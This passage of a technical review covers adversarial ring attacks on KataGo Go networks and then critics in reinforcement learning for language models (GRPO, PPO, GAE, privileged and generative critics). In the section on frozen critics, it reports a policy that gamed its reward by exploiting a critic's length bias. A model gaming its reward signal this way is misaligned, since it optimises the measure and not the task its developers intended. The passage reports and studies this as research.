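Adding the missing positions to the training data largely solved the problem for known attacks, as it should if missing data were the whole problem. After the developers added positions from the two new attacks on the December 2023 network, the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Convolutional networks and a transformer also share the weakness although they process the board differently, which suggests that the cause is something common to their training.

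The rival explanation is that the networks generalise badly about rings even after training on many examples. The nine rounds of adversarial training support it. All nine adversaries used rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to humans and hardly change how difficult the attack is to stop. An amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the smaller group inside first. But the program's defence against one variation often failed against the next.

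Forgetting doesn't explain these failures. One commenter in the online discussion had suggested that a program might learn to avoid rings in one corner, then forget this while learning about another. But in the experiment, each repaired program could generally still beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data included games from every previous round.

The repair results are therefore evidence against the simple coverage explanation that the network only needs more examples of rings. It may still need more varied examples, because each round added many games but they all came from one adversary with a particular style of play. The data covered rings well in terms of the broad feature a human would use, but did not cover each new variation in the details that the network seems to have used. The coverage a learner needs thus depends on how it generalises, and the experiments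 do not completely separate the effects of coverage and generalisation.

The transformer result shows that the weakness does not require convolution, so Wu's account of the network design can't fully explain it. But a transformer could also learn a counting rule that fails on rings, since ordinary self-play puts little pressure on it to learn a better one. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

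Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may do little to push a program to explore unusual strategies. The gift attack fits this view because a faulty rule for counting liberties around a ring would not explain it. Training against a varied population of opponents might expose more weaknesses, but they did not test this. They also suggest training on a much larger collection of attacks. The obstacle is computation, since finding new attacks took 18 times as much of it as learning to defend against them.

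Extra training on misjudged positions can also make a network's estimates worse elsewhere. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes a 2023 network trained further on a wide range of 9 × 9 positions, including many that the main networks had misjudged. It is among the strongest KataGo networks for 9 × 9 boards, but according to the page, it will have lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes accurately.

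### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play at almost the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results against ring attacks. Since Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to such an attack, the change of design alone is weak evidence that KataGo can now resist them.

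Researchers also still use the older networks to evaluate positions. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses the same May 2024 network that lost 75% of its games to a ring adversary at 4,096 visits to label 200,000 positions as winning or losing. The positions come from games between strong players, where large rings are rare, so this weakness probably affects few of the labels. The network would be unreliable on positions that an adversary had chosen.

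Exact solvers do not rely on a value estimate for the final answer. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. A proof must include an answer to every opposing move that could matter, however low the probability a policy network gives it. The solvers save work by identifying the part of the board that affects the result and ignoring moves outside it. The study analyses 83 solved problems on the full-size board, each much narrower than working out who wins a whole game.

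## Critics for large language models

Many critics for large language models learn from answers that a checker has marked right or wrong, much as KataGo's value output learns from the final results of games. Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text and then improve it by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model begins to write kinds of answers that it rarely wrote before, so a critic trained on its early answers has little data on these new kinds.

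### Text as a sequence of states

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to treat text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The policy is the language model, which gives each possible token a probability. Adding the chosen token to the text produces the next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The reward is usually zero until the response ends, and γ is usually 1.

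If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of a state is the probability that the model will answer correctly from that state. A critic is a second network trained to predict this probability. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number.

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. The simplest advantage is the outcome R minus the critic's estimate, R − V(s). On a problem the model solves 20% of the time, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.8 and a wrong one has −0.2. On a problem it solves 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. Subtracting the estimate makes the updates less noisy because the model learns little from expected results.

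### Group averages in place of a critic

Early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct responses get 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. GRPO then divides these numbers by the group's standard deviation.

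*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the DeepSeek-R1 model showed strong reasoning with GRPO. The developers wanted to save memory and simplify their code, and they distrusted the critics' estimates.

Group averages have drawbacks too. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so when one mistake follows ten good steps, training discourages all eleven equally. Training also has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which wastes time when lengths vary widely. Both problems grow as responses get longer, and they helped bring critics back in 2025 and 2026.

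*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) was an early step in that return. It introduced two changes that later methods kept, according to *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The critic trains on finished responses before the policy starts to change, and it learns from final outcomes instead of its own later estimates.

### Long answers that the first policy gets wrong

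Training the critic in advance requires choosing which policy's responses it should learn from. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this choice in *S3AC*, published in October, using a 35-billion-parameter model trained to solve problems with checkable answers. In a sample from the initial policy, 5.0% of responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% at training step 1,600.

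Shen and colleagues score a correct answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, so the average outcome of a long response rose from −0.90 under the initial policy to about +0.24 under the later one. A critic that had learned from the early sample to expect long responses to fail would have been right about the initial policy, but its estimates for the later policy would have been too low by about 1.14, more than half the range between the two scores.

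One experiment compared two critics, called the coverage critic and the on-policy critic. The coverage critic learned from policies of different strengths saved from earlier experiments, while the on-policy critic learned only from the initial policy. Both runs started with the same language model, and both critics kept learning from its new responses.

| | Coverage critic | On-policy critic |
|---|---|---|
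| Responses used in advance | 327,680 | 65,536 |
| Tokens in those responses | 7.08 billion | 0.74 billion |
| Average length in tokens | about 21,600 | about 11,300 |
| Average score on seven benchmarks at step 1,600 | 80.78 | 79.86 |

Early in training, the coverage critic predicted outcomes better than the on-policy critic, and the policy learned faster. The difference in prediction then narrowed as the on-policy critic learned from the improving policy's responses.

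The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the coverage critic also had five times as many responses and almost ten times as many tokens. Variety is a plausible cause, since the initial policy produced so few long successes, but a clean test would use equal amounts of data. The final difference of 0.9 points is also small, and Shen and colleagues did not systematically measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

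Besides poor coverage, the critic's new output layer was an obstacle. It had just 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared size of the first ten updates, so the usual cap on update size also shrank the changes to the rest of the network. Smaller starting weights for this layer cut the early prediction error from 0.72 to 0.45. A looser cap reduced the share of capped updates from 99.7% to 12.5% but left the final prediction error about the same.

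The critic also helps choose which problems the policy attempts. S3AC combines the critic's estimate with the problem's past results to get an estimated success rate p, and accepts the problem with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 4p(1 − p)

The minimum was 0.3 in most of the experiments, as here. A problem with p = 0.5 is always accepted, and one with p = 0 is accepted 30% of the time. The minimum gives the policy a chance to correct the critic when the critic wrongly rates a problem as hopeless.

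The 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5 on the seven benchmarks with the full method, compared with 76.4 with a modern version of GRPO. Each training step took 27% to 40% longer across the models tested.

### Where bootstrapping enters

S3AC's critic learns from final outcomes, so an error in one estimate does not enter the target for another. Gaps in the data still affect it, because the network has to generalise from the responses in its training data to unfamiliar ones, and because the correct values change as the policy improves. For example, if the initial policy would have finished a half-written proof incorrectly, the same text may have a much higher value under a later policy.

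Bootstrapping enters when the critic's estimates are combined into the policy's learning signal, through a method called generalised advantage estimation (GAE). For a state with D tokens still to come, and no reward before the end, the advantage is

A(s₀) = (1 − λ) × [V(s₁) + λV(s₂) + … + λ^(D−2) V(s_(D−1))] + λ^(D−1) × R − V(s₀)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. At λ = 1 this is R − V(s₀), which uses no later estimates. At λ = 0 it is V(s₁) − V(s₀), the change in the estimate after one token.

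Suppose the estimated chance of success starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after a good step, and falls to 0.2 after a bad one, and the answer turns out to be wrong. At λ = 1, the good step gets an advantage of −0.5 and the bad one −0.8. At λ = 0, they get +0.3 and −0.6. Bootstrapping can therefore reward a good step in a failed response, provided the estimates are right.

Long responses require a λ very close to 1. At λ = 0.95, the outcome's weight in the advantage of a token 1,000 tokens before the end is about 5 × 10⁻²³. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that DeepSeek-R1's published comparison for long responses tested only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1, and that several other studies also used values low enough to make the outcome's weight negligible. Some of the evidence against critics may therefore reflect a poor choice of λ.

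S3AC adjusts λ to the response length T:

λ = 1 − 1/(1.5T)

For a response of 24,000 tokens, λ is about 0.99997. In the first token's advantage, the real outcome then has a weight of 0.51 and the critic's later estimates have a weight of 0.49. Wei and colleagues note that these weights are nearly the same for any long response.

An invented example shows how a coverage gap can bias this signal. Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways, one leading to a short solution and the other to a long one, and both succeed half the time. If success scores +1 and failure scores −1, both openings are worth 0. The critic's values are correct for the prompt and the short solution, but it assigns −0.9 to every later state of the long solution. The long opening then gets an average advantage of 0.49 × (−0.9) + 0.51 × 0 = −0.44, while the short opening gets 0. Training would steer the model away from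 long solutions, leaving the critic with fewer of the responses that could correct its error.

At λ = 1, both openings would average 0. Venkatraman and colleagues explain that an inaccurate critic then makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction. They still found that a little bootstrapping helped, as lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the reward on a set of reasoning puzzles. As with the Atari agents, bootstrapping can amplify an error that began elsewhere, but here it also reduces noise.

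### Policies that exploit the critic's errors

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic more severely by freezing it and using its estimates as the only reward for the policy, a 4-billion-parameter mathematics model. The frozen critic gave longer responses lower scores, even when comparing responses to the same problem with the same outcome. When the raw score was the reward, the policy exploited this bias, and its responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps.

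Li and colleagues corrected the score for length and then converted it to pass or fail, so the policy could no longer gain by raising a score that already passed. After 300 steps, one of the resulting policies averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for training with real answer checks and 40.0% for the initial policy. Because these gains are so small, the comparison is weak evidence of how the two rewards would differ over longer training.

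The frozen critic continued to work well under ordinary changes in the policy. In stable runs, its ability to rank correct responses above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. That ability declined only in a run where the policy almost stopped finishing its responses.

The critic failed when responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and only 0.7% of responses finished within that limit. Only 21% of the responses it marked as correct were correct, compared with about 89% at limits of 5,120 tokens or more. After a policy was trained under the short limit, the share of training problems it solved rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its score on separate problems with a longer limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The short limit itself may have caused part of that fall, since it discourages long reasoning.

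Developers can also create a gap by filtering the data. Some discard responses that reach the length limit, because these have no final answer to check. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) show that applying this filter to both the policy and the critic destabilises training. Suppose one approach finishes half the time and is correct in 80% of the finished cases. Its real success rate is 40%, but a critic that sees only finished responses learns 80%. The policy can then move towards approaches that often reach the length limit. Zhou and colleagues filter only the policy's data and keep the unfinished responses for the critic.

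### Critics that reason before they estimate

An ordinary critic reads the text and produces its estimate in one pass through the network, however hard the problem is. Shan and colleagues argue that this limits what the critic can represent. They trained such critics, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the success of one fixed policy, and the larger ones were hardly more accurate than the smaller.

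A generative critic published in April 2026 writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the same unfinished solution has different values for a weak policy and a strong one. With this prompt but no training on the policy's results, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. A strong model can evaluate whether the reasoning so far is sound and still estimate poorly how often this particular policy will finish correctly.

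Shan and colleagues then tested both kinds of critic on problems increasingly unlike their training data:

| Shift from the training data | Problems | Generative critic's error | Ordinary critic's error | How much lower the generative critic's error is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepScaleR | 0.053 | 0.067 | 20% |
| Mild | MATH500 | 0.080 | 0.131 | 39% |
| Moderate | AIME 2024 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 52% |
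| High | GPQA | 0.030 | 0.058 | 49% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets than on familiar problems. But neither critic's error rose steadily as the problems became less familiar, and both critics were more accurate on AIME than on familiar problems. This may be because AIME problems are hard, so most attempts fail and a low estimate is usually close. The test varied the problems but not the policy, so it gives only indirect evidence about how accurate the critics would be as the policy improves.

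In full training runs, models trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 with an ordinary critic and 50.2 with GRPO. The generative critic needed about 2.1 times as much computation per training round as standard PPO.

### Critics that can see the answer

A critic is used only in training, so it can use information that the policy never receives, such as the correct answer. Researchers call such a critic privileged. The extra information must not depend on the token the critic is helping to evaluate. The critic can use a reference solution but not the result of the current response, because subtracting an estimate based on that result would cancel part of the learning signal.

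Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics privileged information in four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, and these critics outperformed ordinary ones in all four. The largest gain came in Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell at a time and the critic could see the solved grid. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move, while a privileged one can compare the move with the solution. Privileged information may make unfamiliar responses easier to judge, but it doesn't add missing responses to the data.

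The benefit of giving the critic privileged information depends on the task. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that this information can lead to overfitting when there are few training problems. The critic may not need to be large. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 65.2 on tests outside its training area with a 1.7-billion-parameter privileged critic, compared with 64.7 with the standard version of the method.

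A developer can also combine the critic with a group average. Venkatraman and colleagues' method, TETHER, subtracts

(1 − ρ) × (average outcome of the other responses) + ρ × V(s)

TETHER starts with ρ = 0 and adjusts ρ according to which mixture best predicted earlier outcomes. In Sudoku, an ordinary critic did worse than group averages, and TETHER made up only part of the difference. Yet ρ ended higher in Sudoku than in any other task, so the critic had become useful by the end. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic's poor early estimates slowed the policy's learning, and that the delay compounded.

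### When a critic is worth its cost

A group average is unbiased apart from a constant scale, but it is noisy. Using a critic's later estimates reduces the noise and may add bias. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update based on B responses points in the ideal direction by

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the accuracy of the average update's direction, with 1 being perfect, and ν measures the noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but can't raise the result above c. Suppose a critic has c = 0.9 and ν = 100, while group averages have c = 1 and ν = 1,000:

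| Responses per update | Critic | Group averages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The critic gives better updates until the batch reaches about 3,700 responses. After that, its bias costs more than the noise it removes.

More than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, broadly followed this pattern. In mathematics, the best version with a critic beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 responses. With 1,024 or more responses, GRPO matched or beat every version with a critic, and it clearly beat the one that relied most on bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues measured c and ν only in simulated control tasks, so the formula is a less certain explanation for the language-model results. All the critics they trained had privileged information, and an ordinary critic might lose its lead at a smaller number of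 responses.

### Agents that use tools

A language model can also work over many turns, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. Each result becomes part of the state, so the next state depends on files, web pages or program errors as well as on the model's tokens. The critic then has to estimate values for a much wider range of states.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, adapted GAE to this setting. Their version skips the text of each tool result and compares the estimate at the end of one action with the estimate at the start of the next. They also update the critic twice for each policy update to keep up with the changing policy. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, their method raised a model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same stabilising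 technique reached 27.0%. Z.AI used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model.

Hou and colleagues considered it essential to train the critic extensively in advance. *Li2SAO* (2026) tested a critic without this advance training. It did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning and better on multi-turn tasks, but it lagged well behind early in training. *Li2SAO* therefore uses group comparisons until the critic has learned enough.

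In Wei and colleagues' tests on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, critics also had an advantage when data were scarce. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, both methods with a critic beat GRPO, by up to 5.9 points. With 2,048, all three methods scored within 0.6 points of each other. One critic method matched GRPO's score with about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours instead of 342), but with 2,048 attempts per update GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation than the critic methods. Each setting had only one training run.

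Bootstrapping from a poor critic can be worse than assuming failure. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), some attempts at phone tasks stopped before they were finished. GAE would normally use the critic's estimate for the last state. Replacing that estimate with zero, the lowest possible return, is a simple form of pessimism, and it led to faster learning and higher final success. In the same experiments, starting with an untrained critic made the policy collapse immediately.

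Researchers disagree about how finely a critic should assign credit. *CAPO* (2026) favours judging whole actions, such as a complete command, because single tokens correspond poorly to an agent's decisions. Hou and colleagues found that judging tokens worked better on mathematics problems with a Python tool, scoring 89.8% on one benchmark compared with at most 87.3% for judging whole turns. The best choice may depend on how much reasoning each turn contains.

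The effect of broader critic data on multi-turn agents is less clear. Shen and colleagues tested only single-turn problems, and Hou and colleagues stress the amount of data collected in advance more than its variety. Venkatraman and colleagues propose training critics on responses from many policies but did not test the idea.

Neither a critic nor a group average helps much if no attempt succeeds. When every response in a group fails, each one's reward equals the average, so its advantage is zero. A critic trained only on failures would learn to predict failure, which also leaves almost no signal. In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a task needs ten useful actions in a row and the policy picks each with a probability of 20%, the first success takes at least 1.2 million groups of eight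 attempts on average.

When every attempt in a group fails, their method favours attempts in which a larger share of steps led to something the agent had not yet seen in that attempt. It improved several group-based methods on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on simulated shopping. But when they resumed failed attempts from where each had stopped, the attempts in which the agent had seen more were not significantly more likely to succeed.
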